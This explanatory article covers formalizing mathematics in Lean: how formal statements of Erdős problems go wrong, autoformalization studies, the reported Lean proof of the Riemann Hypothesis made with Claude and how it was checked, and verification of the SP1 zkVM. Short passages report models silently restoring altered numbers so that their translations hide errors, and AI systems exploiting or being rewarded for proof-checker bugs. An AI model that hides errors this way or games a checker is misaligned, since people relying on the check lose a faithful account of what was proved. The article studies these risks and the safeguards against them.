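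A literature search found no earlier solution, although Carl Pomerance soon showed that he could get one by extending his own earlier paper. Tao described the problem as solved in its spirit, "as reconstructed by the Erdos problem website community". That qualification is necessary because Erdős can't confirm what he meant. Tao also pointed out that nobody had answered the question before partly because it was originally worded poorly.

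### Five ways to get a statement wrong

In both cases, the difficulty was in the prose. Translators can also introduce errors of their own.

The simplest mistake is to leave out a condition. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem #123* concerns three whole numbers a, b and c, no two of which share a factor above 1. The problem is whether every large enough number is a sum of different numbers of the form aᵏbˡcᵐ, none of which divides another. If a, b and c are all 1, they meet the condition, but the only number of that form is 1, so the answer is no. The Lean version rules out this case by requiring a, b and c to be greater than 1.

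A translator can also write hypotheses that contradict each other. Suppose someone types `n < 0` instead of `n > 0` for a natural number n. No natural number is below 0, so Lean will accept a proof of any claim about such an n, including that n equals 7. One way to catch this is to prove that at least one example satisfies all the hypotheses.

Some errors come from default values. Division in Lean has to return a number for every input, so 1/0 is defined as 0. This means x = 0 satisfies 1/x = 0 in Lean, although the equation has no solution in ordinary mathematics. Similarly, subtraction of natural numbers gives 0 for 3 − 5. The statements above contain both operations and are safe only because of their other conditions. In problem 124, d is at least 3, so d − 1 is never 0. In problem 728, a + b has to exceed n.

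Changing the order of "for every" and "there exists" can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Problem 401, a relative of 728, could mean either that infinitely many n work or that all large n work. The first means that for every N there is a larger n that works, and the second means that there is some N beyond which every n works. According to the Erdős Problems page, as copied on primereboot, Barreto and a collaborator proved the problem as stated with help from ChatGPT, while Sothanaphan, also using ChatGPT, disproved the version for all large n.

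The order of the quantifiers matters in the Lean statement of 728 too. It fixes ε first and then requires solutions for every C and C′, however small. If a translator had put C and C′ first and let ε depend on them, the problem would again be trivial. For C = 1 and C′ = 2, for example, take n = b = 1,000 and a = 10. The gap of 10 lies between log 1,000, about 6.9, and twice that, and every ε below 0.01 satisfies the other conditions. The same construction works for any C and C′.

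Finally, a definition may differ from common usage. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, while many mathematicians start them at 1. "Every natural number has finitely many divisors" is true if they start at 1, but false in Lean because every number divides 0. The earlier definition that counted every natural number as "even" was the same kind of error.

Provers can help find these mistakes. When an error makes a hard problem trivial or false, a prover may quickly return a suspiciously short proof or disproof, as happened with the faulty version of the Poincaré conjecture. In the discussion that Nguyễn started, Joseph Myers suggested running an AI system on the whole formal-conjectures collection and reporting every faulty statement it exposed, along with the system's successes and failures. This approach wouldn't catch an error that leaves the problem about as hard as before.

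### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers who want to compare translation systems need to score thousands of formal statements, and they have three main ways to do it.

One check is back-translation, in which a model or a person turns the Lean back into prose without looking at the original, and someone compares the two versions. Sothanaphan did something similar for the whole proof of Problem 728, working with ChatGPT to turn the Lean into a readable paper. He checked the result by hand as carefully as a journal submission and listed the part of the Lean file that corresponds to each lemma. Back-translation can fail when a model recognizes a well-known problem and writes down the familiar version, which would hide an error in the Lean.

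Another way to check a translation is to ask a model whether the prose and the Lean have the same meaning. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, used Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge and compared it with GPT-5.4-mini on 200 outputs. The two models agreed on 88.5% of the statements and 84.5% of the proofs. People who checked 100 of the judge's verdicts on statements and 100 on proofs agreed with 94 and 90 of them, respectively. That is good enough to compare systems, but it leaves considerable doubt about any one statement.

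The third way is to prove in Lean that the new statement is equivalent to a trusted one, like testing a definition of "even" by proving that it agrees with another. Gui and colleagues describe how ProofBridge, a 2025 system that translates theorems together with their proofs, uses this idea. Its developers count the outputs that Lean accepts and then how many of those are equivalent to a reference version.

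Lean's kernel can check a proof that two formal statements are equivalent, but such a proof doesn't show that they mean the same thing. Any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, because each can be proved without assuming the other. If equivalence were enough, 2 + 2 = 4 would be a faithful translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. A useful test therefore has to restrict the proof of equivalence to short, routine steps, so it will sometimes reject a faithful statement written in an unusual way. It also needs a trusted formal version to compare against, which a newly formalized problem doesn't have.

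#### Models that correct what they translate

Autoformalization is the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. Gui and colleagues tested seven models on 744 problems from two standard collections to see whether they translate problems as written. Two of the models, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, were built to translate proofs, four were built to prove formal statements, and one, Gemini-3.1-Pro, is a general-purpose model.

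The first test changed only the wording of the proofs, so a faithful translator should do equally well on each version, but some scores fell and others rose. On one collection, ProofBridge produced fully correct translations of 21.3% of the original proofs and 17.6% of those in two of the paraphrased styles. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score rose from 1.2% to 12.7% on one style. ProofBridge scored higher than Gemini on the original wording but lower on all four paraphrases, so a ranking based on one style of writing can be misleading.

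The second test changed one number or symbol, sometimes making the argument wrong. For example, a proof might go from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 16 instead of 2x = 14. A faithful translation would include the mistake, so Lean could reject the step. Most models restored the original. Among outputs that clearly contained one version or the other, the five models not built for translating proofs kept the change 6.3% of the time. ProofBridge kept it 41.8% of the time and ProofFlow 26.1%. In one case, the altered proof rewrote 4 as 5², and ProofBridge put back 2².

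The models kept changes to theorem statements more often than changes to proofs. On one collection, ProofBridge kept 78.6% of the altered numbers in statements and 39.4% of those in proofs. But Gemini kept only 22.8% of the altered numbers in statements. If a user deliberately changes a familiar problem and the model restores the original, the model will produce the wrong theorem, and the proof may still pass every check in Lean.

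The study probably overstates the problem for someone who uses a good system carefully. The researchers took one output per problem, used mostly small models, and asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages a model to repair mistakes. They suggest that instructions to preserve errors and gaps might help. Still, the results match what GPT-6 Astra did with the bad polynomial factorization, and show that a user can't rely on a translator to reveal errors in the prose.

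#### What Lean certifies and what a judge decides

*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties of a good translation. Lean can certify two of them: that the code passes its checks and that the proof is complete. A judge has to decide the other two: whether the theorem means the same as the original and whether the proof follows the original argument. The paper describes these comparisons as undecidable. The equivalence of two formal statements is known to be undecidable, and comparing a formal statement with prose is further complicated because the prose may have no single exact meaning.

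The system, AIProver, is a language model together with software that lets it work with Lean. Its developers used a reward that takes the meaning of the theorem into account:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| No answer | 0 |
| Lean reports errors | 0.05 |
| Complete proof of the wrong theorem | 0.30 |
| Unfinished proof of the right theorem | 0.50 |
| Complete proof of a partly right theorem | 0.60 |
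| Complete proof of the right theorem | more than 0.90 |

AlphaProof could learn from mistranslated problems because its task was only to prove the statements it was given. AIProver also has to write the statement, so a valid proof of the wrong theorem is a failure and receives a lower reward than an unfinished proof of the right one. The training data include reference formalizations for comparison. The reward doesn't cover whether the proof follows the original argument, because Jana and colleagues know of no reliable way to check that.

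AIProver was tested on 771 theorems for which no public Lean version could be found. The original model produced a complete proof of the right theorem within four attempts for 15.7% of them, and AIProver did so for 36.7%. Aristotle managed 18.4%. The coding agent Claude Code reached 41.9% on its own and 79.8% when it used AIProver as a specialist helper, at about $1.55 per attempt. Even the best combination failed on about a fifth of the theorems, and a user couldn't have identified which completed proofs were of the wrong theorem using Lean alone.

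### Is checking a statement cheaper than checking a proof?

A common argument for formalization is that people need to read only the statement, which takes far less work than reading the proof. This is a good argument for problem 728. The Lean statement above is four lines long and uses factorials, divisibility and logarithms, all of which Mathlib already defines, whereas Sothanaphan's prose version of the proof has fourteen lemmas. Reading only the statement saves much less work for problem 124, because the proof is just a paragraph long.

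Working out what Erdős meant took more effort than reading the Lean. But prose proofs of the easier version of 124 and the first version of 728 would have raised the same question, so formalization neither creates nor removes this work. It may help, because people who have to choose between two exact statements are more likely to notice that the prose allows both.

Once people have checked a formal statement, they can reuse it for any number of proof attempts, without rereading it when a new model appears. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark built this way. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems on his website that were open in August 2026, and a system scores only by proving or disproving the Lean version. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. Epoch AI (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, including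 solutions found outside the benchmark.

The argument is weaker when the statement needs new definitions. In the discussion of problem 124, Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. Part of the conjecture is that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, are always equal. At the time, Mathlib had a definition of elliptic curves but not of either quantity. Someone would have to define both, and anyone relying on a proof would have to check those definitions and any other new ones they depend on.

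The risk of error grows with the number of definitions, as it does with the number of steps in a prose proof. If each new definition independently has a 1% chance of containing a subtle error, a statement that uses two of them has a 98% chance of being right, but one that uses 200 has only a 13% chance.

A poor definition can make a formal statement differ from the intended one only if the statement depends on it. Jana and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, working from target statements supplied by mathematicians and producing six billion tokens of output. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2, so its formal statement needs only basic arithmetic. The proof needs a great deal of advanced theory, and experts who reviewed it thought many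 of the definitions were poor. Poor definitions in the proof make the code harder to reuse but give no reason to doubt the theorem, because the kernel has checked that the conclusion follows, whatever those definitions mean.

When someone formalizes a whole theory or textbook, readers want the definitions too, and no short final statement makes it safe to ignore them. Current systems are least reliable at this kind of work. Jana and colleagues cite ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level examples, on which the best agent wrote code that compiled for 61.8% of the statements but matched the intended meaning for only 11.2%. At least four in five of the statements that compiled therefore had the wrong meaning. They also cite Meta's AutoformBot, which has formalized 26 textbooks. Its developers still consider human involvement essential.

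People can test a new definition by proving familiar facts about it, and later users may find errors when a theorem they expect to hold turns out to be false. Mathlib's older definitions have had years of such use. For a single theorem, the simplest protection is for a person to write the formal statement. On Erdős problem 367, Alexeev let Aristotle complete the Lean proof but formalized the final statement by hand to guard against exploits by the AI, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. The work took two to three hours.

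## The Riemann Hypothesis: checking 17 million lines of Lean

Before a prover can attempt an Erdős problem, people have to settle on a formal statement, but the Riemann Hypothesis already had one in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that wrote it. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined the statement long before anyone had a proof.

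On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. He released the proof as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a conventional paper, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. That is about seven times the size of Mathlib. Someone who read one line per second for 40 hours a week would need more than two years to finish. But the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct.

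### The hypothesis in plain words

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any number. For the first trillion whole numbers, it predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026).

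The Riemann Hypothesis limits how large the miss can be. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the error for the numbers up to x is less than

√x × log x / (8π)

whenever x is at least 2,657. For a trillion, this gives a limit of about 1.1 million. People can count the primes up to a trillion and confirm that the formula does better than that, but they can't count forever, and only a proof covers every x.

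Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. For s greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The same function can be written as a product with one factor for each prime, so it contains information about primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the "real part". The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It is also zero at infinitely many other points, and the hypothesis is that all of these have real part 1/2.

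Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, and the wave's height grows in proportion to x raised to the zero's real part. When x is a trillion, x to the power 1/2 is a million, while x to the power 0.9 is about 63 billion. A single zero with real part 0.9 would eventually make the formula's errors far larger than Schoenfeld's limit.

### Mathlib's definition

Mathlib states the hypothesis as follows:

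```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop` | Gives a name to a statement, without claiming that it is true |
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any later number in that list, |
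| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

The definition avoids several of the traps from the Erdős problems. It uses `n + 1` so that the list begins at −2 rather than 0. Because `s.re` is a real number, Lean also treats 1 / 2 as a real number and doesn't round it down. The zeta function has no value at 1, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Lean assigns it one anyway, as it does for 1/0, but the value from Mathlib's definition isn't zero. The condition `s ≠ 1` is therefore unnecessary, but including it means readers don't have to check that value.

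The remaining risk is in `riemannZeta`, whose definition depends on many others. A reader doesn't have to read them all, because Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals the sum above wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is smooth in the complex sense everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, so if Mathlib's function has them, it is Riemann's.

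### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. Roughly speaking, Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most 10 solutions. Mathematicians use derivatives to find how often a zero repeats. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody could use the same argument for the original hypothesis.

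Alpöge's substitute is a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. Each lift replaces one repetition. According to the note, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude suggested that a sum over the primes up to X needs a chain of about √X lifts. If X is a trillion, the chain would have about a million lifts.

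The work took about six weeks. HeadTopics reports that it began in earnest on 6 October, that combining several methods led to a breakthrough on 15 November, and that Alpöge and Claude reached a more general theorem the next day. Alpöge says he chose the setting and Claude then "far outpaced" him. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he acknowledges in a footnote that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He based that account on a machine-written summary, so this outline of the proof may contain mistakes even though the proof is valid.

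The more general theorem concerns Dirichlet L-functions. These are sums like the zeta function, but with a repeating pattern of weights. One of the simplest is

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

Numbers one above a multiple of 4 have a plus sign here, and numbers one below have a minus sign. The zeros of this function determine how evenly the primes are split between the two groups. Alpöge's library proves the corresponding hypothesis for every pattern of this kind. It doesn't cover the wider families of L-functions, although Alpöge expects to extend the method to some of them.

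### Possible failures and the checks that rule them out

The joint statement uses four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before the announcement. The criteria are that the formal statement is right, the library compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. According to the post, AI-generated Lean code needs these tests before anyone relies on it, and for many of OpenAI's formalized manuscripts, nobody had yet run them systematically.

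Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the most detailed set of checks, which he ran at MIT with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Other people repeated many of them. Together they address the main ways in which the release could have fallen short of a proof:

1. The code might not compile, or files might be missing. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors on the day of the announcement, and dozens of other people reported the same result.
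2. The proof might rely on an unproved assumption. For each of the five main theorems, `#print axioms` lists only Lean's three standard axioms. The library also declares no axioms of its own.
3. Someone might have altered Mathlib, for example by changing the definition of the zeta function. Sutherland compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries with the official copies, and they were identical byte for byte.
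4. The theorem might not be the Riemann Hypothesis, despite its name. Members of the community wrote a separate file that contains Mathlib's statement and imports nothing but Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode in the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
5. Mathlib's own statement might be wrong. Experts had already reviewed it. As a further test, Sutherland used the proof to derive other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis, as HeadTopics reports.
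6. The release might contain code that interferes with Lean during the check. The final checks therefore used an export, a data file containing the finished terms and nothing that can run. Someone also rebuilt the library on an isolated machine with no network connection and got the same export, more than 61.5 billion bytes long, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.
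7. Lean's kernel might have a bug that lets an invalid proof through. Several other checkers examined the proof as well.

The fifth check is useful because some of the known equivalents don't mention the zeta function. Jeffrey Lagarias published a well-known example in 2002. Let σ(n) be the sum of the numbers that divide n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when every positive whole number n satisfies

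σ(n) ≤ H + eᴴ × log H

For n = 12 the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.3, so the inequality only just holds. A Lean proof of a statement like this one would help a reader who distrusts Mathlib's definition of zeta. That reader could check a few definitions from school mathematics and then rely on the published proof that the statement is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis.

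The checkers for the seventh item differ in how much independent evidence they add.

| Checker | How it relates to the others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Part of Lean, written in C++ | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Written separately, in Rust | Accepted the full export in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean, closely following the official kernel | Accepted every module, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
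| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a proof of its own consistency | Accepted the full export in about 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| con-ron | A Rust version of con-leche | Accepted the full export |

On 22 November, Sutherland was still running an end-to-end comparison and a check of the full export by the official kernel, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities had already reported that both kinds of check passed when others ran them. The official kernel had also accepted every module separately, and con-leche's comparison mode had matched all five theorems. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

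Alpöge made his announcement the day after Anthropic's shares began trading and called the timing "horrible". Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders don't have to trust the company, because anyone with a large enough computer can download the files and repeat the checks.

### Checkers that come with a proof

Checking a proof with several programs works well if their bugs are unrelated and nobody is looking for them. In July 2026 the official kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda both accepted a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture because of two unrelated bugs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that developers released a fix one hour after learning of the kernel bug, and that the nanoda bug had been fixed the week before. By then AI models had become good at finding such bugs, so it was no longer safe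 to assume that two checkers would never accept the same false proof.

Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, looked for a way to rule out such bugs. He first tried to make a checker justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that this took too much extra work for every proof. A verified checker avoids that extra work because someone proves once that its method is sound, and it can then run at full speed.

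The result was con-leche. Its soundness proof interprets every type in Lean as a set, and every term as a member of its type's set. A true statement corresponds to a set with a member, and a false one, such as 2 = 5, to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of 2 = 5, that proof would be a member of the empty set, which is impossible. So con-leche can't accept a proof of a false statement, however the author constructed it. This also answers the worry that Lean's logic itself might contain a contradiction. Adding more checkers couldn't rule that out, because every correctly written checker would accept the contradiction.

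The guarantee applies only to con-leche and con-ron, although ENTER.CO also credits nanoda with it. The value of nanoda is that someone else wrote it. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) expected lean4lean's developers to finish a similar proof within months.

#### What users still have to trust

The soundness proof assumes that the set theory it uses is free of contradictions. Few mathematicians doubt this, but a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 shows that they can't prove it without assuming something at least as strong.

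The proof is about con-leche's source code, but computers run a compiled version. A bug in Lean's compiler, or in the software that handles very large numbers, could make the compiled program accept something the source code would reject. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a programming language with its own compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed.

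The checking is also somewhat circular. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof, so a bug in that kernel could have let a flawed soundness proof through. Claude wrote con-leche and its soundness proof under Breitner's close supervision, so models from the same family produced both the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and one of the programs that checked it. This would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker, but Chris Bailey wrote nanoda independently, and people wrote the official kernel years before Claude existed. A false proof could have passed only if all of these checkers had accepted the same invalid step.

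Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers the objection that one computer is marking another's homework. It answers that the two programs work very differently. Claude produces text by statistical prediction, while a proof checker applies fixed rules literally.

It also matters whether anyone was trying to exploit a bug. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent attempt this in Lean unless someone had asked it to. This is only partly reassuring, because a training system can still reward a bug that a model hits by chance, as the faulty DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs show. The checks described above are much stronger evidence, and after them the theorem seems very unlikely to be false. James Maynard of Oxford was 98% or 99% confident before most of the results were in, as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis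 been solved?*.

Checking may become harder to organize as proofs grow. De Moura lists an existing Lean project with more than 50 million lines and mentions proposals for libraries of over a billion, almost 60 times the length of Alpöge's proof. The current method exports the whole proof and has each outside checker start from the beginning. De Moura says this won't work at that scale, and his team is developing smaller export files and ways to recheck only what has changed.

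### Masullo's 900-page draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a second proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Its author, Alessandro Maria Masullo, is an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. The draft is about 900 pages long, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. He released it incomplete and said it was not fit for submission.

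Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate at Stanford, thought the proof was credible and had no major gaps. He also said its approach was completely different from Alpöge's. But TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that Vakil later said several people had used AI to find potential problems. Masullo still has to address these, so nobody yet knows whether the proof works.

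A draft of this length would probably need repairs even if its main idea were sound. By the earlier calculation about long proofs, a 900-page proof with 20 steps per page would have about a 17% chance of containing no errors if each step had a 99.99% chance of being right.

Alpöge's proof doesn't show that Masullo's is valid. If the Riemann Hypothesis is true, Masullo's conclusion is true, but his argument may still be invalid. Alpöge's proof doesn't make Masullo's work redundant either, because specialists could read a correct proof by another method, and it could lead to theorems that Alpöge's method can't prove.

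A Lean proof of the final theorem would no longer show whether Masullo's draft is correct, because the translator could cite Alpöge's library and finish in one line. Even a translator that meant to follow the draft might replace a bad step with a good one, as GPT-6 Astra did with the polynomial. To test Masullo's argument, someone would have to state his main intermediate results in Lean, compare each statement with the draft, and check that each proof uses only what he had established by that point.

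Checkers took about a day to establish from the Lean proof that Alpöge's theorem was true, but number theorists may need years to learn why. Experts spent months on Masullo's draft and could discuss its ideas, but they still don't know whether it is correct. This doesn't show that AI proofs are more reliable than human ones, because one proof was finished and formal, and the other was a draft that its author would have kept private for longer. Alpöge's 250,000 pages of machine-written prose, which he decided not to publish, would have been much harder to check than Masullo's 900 pages.

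### Correct but not yet understood

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO. Mathematicians broadly agree with him on both points, but they disagree about how much such a proof is worth when no one understands it.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede hold that a proof must be intelligible and shareable, so that other mathematicians can follow the argument and judge it for themselves. On this view, Alpöge has provided excellent evidence that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, but his files are not yet a proof in the full sense. Someone who uses "proof" to mean any valid chain of deductions would already call them one. This part of the disagreement is only about what "proof" means.

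Mathematicians also have a more practical reason to insist on understanding the proof. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Terence Tao said that they prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing fields. Most of them already believed the hypothesis, so they learn little from the news that it is true. They wanted the new ideas, which for now are buried in 175,187 files. In September, 25 mathematicians had made a similar point in an open letter, reported in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, that describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

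Conrad also objected to Alpöge's conduct, calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. One reason for such a view, given in the open letter, is that AI companies announce solutions in a hurry and leave other mathematicians to write them up properly, identify the new methods and credit earlier work. A mathematician who publishes an ordinary paper has usually done this already.

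The best reply is that a theorem can be useful to people who don't know why it is true. Mathematicians have proved many results on the condition that the Riemann Hypothesis or its generalization holds, and certification is enough to remove the condition. For example, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers in 1976 that gives the right answer every time if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. In a later version by Eric Bach, testing a 300-digit number takes at most about 950,000 short calculations. Alpöge's theorem guarantees that this test works, and a programmer can use it without knowing what a theta lift is. (Another method has been known to work unconditionally since 2002, but it is slower.)

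It matters which version of the hypothesis Alpöge proved. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats every six digits, and for a prime p the longest possible period of 1/p is p − 1. Emil Artin conjectured that infinitely many primes reach this maximum. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967, but only by assuming the hypothesis for a wider family of functions than Dirichlet's, so his result remains conditional. Anyone who wants to use Alpöge's theorem has to read its statement to see whether it covers their case.

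In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) emphasizes certainty. He cares most that mathematics is consistent and that science and civilization can rely on it. He knows the difficulty of having experts believe a result they can't vouch for, because the referees of his proof of the Kepler conjecture gave up before they could fully certify it.

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University takes a position between these views. In an Associated Press interview, carried by HeadTopics as *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that when he finishes reading an ordinary paper, he should deeply understand why its result is true. He says he doesn't understand Alpöge's proof yet, but that the computer is "way pickier" than he is. He expects the argument to satisfy him too once he has worked through it.

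This seems right. Because Alpöge's proof has already been checked, mathematicians can study it without the risk of spending months on an argument that fails. But this view assumes that an explanation will follow, and one may not. Contributors to the sphere packing project worried that nobody would tidy up the code after a company had declared the problem solved, and most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts may never be read carefully. The Riemann Hypothesis is famous enough to attract volunteers, but a less famous theorem with an equally long proof might not.

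### Explaining the proof, and the prize

Alpöge says he released only Lean because he didn't want to publish unreadable machine-written "slop". He intends to understand the argument and write it up properly, and expects others to simplify it greatly. The length of the code is a poor guide to how long a readable version would be. The formal proof of the eight-dimensional sphere packing theorem has about 2,400 lines for each page of Viazovska's paper. At that rate, 17.4 million lines would correspond to a paper of about 7,200 pages. This estimate is very rough, because Viazovska could cite much published theory and it isn't known how much of Alpöge's code develops theory that is already in the literature. Still, it suggests that the 250,000-page version contained far more text than a human author would need.

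Rubinstein has published a draft explanation for other mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), and by 25 November other researchers had started on shorter versions of the proof. Someone who shortens the Lean code can rerun the checkers after every change and know at once whether the proof still works. An explanation in prose can't be checked this way, and neither could the Navier–Stokes paper.

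The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but expected the path to "real understanding" to be long and difficult. As with Navier–Stokes, the $1 million prize requires publication followed by at least two years of scrutiny. The mathematical community must also generally accept the solution. The Lean check may help with acceptance, but the two years begin only with publication, and Alpöge has not yet written the paper.

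## A verified processor circuit that still had a bug

The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis fits in three lines, and its meaning will not change. To prove that a product works, engineers need a much longer statement about something that changes with every release. Succinct's SP1 Hypercube is a useful example because outsiders have examined both its Lean proofs and a bug that the proofs missed.

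### Evidence that a program ran correctly

SP1 Hypercube runs a program and produces a short piece of cryptographic evidence along with the result. Anyone can check the evidence without the heavy computing needed to rerun a long program. Faking evidence for a wrong result should be practically impossible. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, wants to use systems of this type, called zkVMs, so that the network's computers can check evidence instead of repeating one another's work. In November 2025, Succinct said that SP1 Hypercube could produce this evidence in real time using 16 graphics processors.

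SP1 treats a program as a series of instructions for a processor that follows RISC-V, an open standard. Each executed instruction becomes a row of numbers in a table, and the numbers must satisfy fixed equations called constraints. Succinct calls a table with its constraints a chip, and engineers call the constraints a circuit, though neither is hardware.

A made-up processor that handles only single digits illustrates this. When it adds 7 and 5, it keeps the last digit, 2, and carries 1. The row for a sum contains the inputs a and b, the result c and the carry k. The constraints require that a + b = c + 10k, c is between 0 and 9, and k is 0 or 1. The row 7, 5, 2, 1 passes. If the designer forgot to limit c to one digit, the row 7, 5, 12, 0 would pass too, so someone could produce evidence for a wrong result. If the designer required k to be 0, no row for 7 + 5 would pass, so the system couldn't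 prove a correct calculation.

A chip's constraints are sound if they accept only correct rows, and complete if they accept every correct row.

### From Rust code to a theorem in Lean

Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* announced on 9 October 2025 that the company and the security firm Nethermind had verified the "entire core" of SP1 Hypercube in Lean, covering 62 instructions. The two had shown that the approach was feasible that spring, as Nethermind's *Proof-of-Concept Formal Verification of SP1 zk chips* (2025) describes. The chain from the code to the proof has five links:

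1. Source code. Succinct's engineers write the constraints in the programming language Rust.
2. Extraction. A special version of the code records every constraint and writes the list out in Lean.
3. Specification. The RISC-V community maintains an official model of its instructions in Sail, a language for describing processors. An automatic tool translates the model into Lean.
4. Theorem. For each instruction, a Lean theorem claims that any row satisfying the constraints has the same effect as the official instruction.
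5. Proof. Engineers prove the theorem, and Lean's kernel checks the proof.

The theorem for addition looks like this:

```lean
theorem correct_add (Main : Vector (Fin KB) 34) (s : SailState)
    (h_cstrs : (constraints Main).allHold)
    (h_is_real : Main[33] = 1)
    (state_cstrs : (constraints Main).initialState s) :
    (spec_add op_c op_b op_a).run s = (sp1_add Main).run s
```

`Main` is a row of 34 numbers, and `s` is the state of the official processor (the contents of its registers and memory). The next three lines are the assumptions that the row satisfies the constraints, that it represents a real instruction and not padding, and that its numbers match `s`. The last line is the claim that, under these assumptions, the official addition and SP1's addition leave the processor in the same state.

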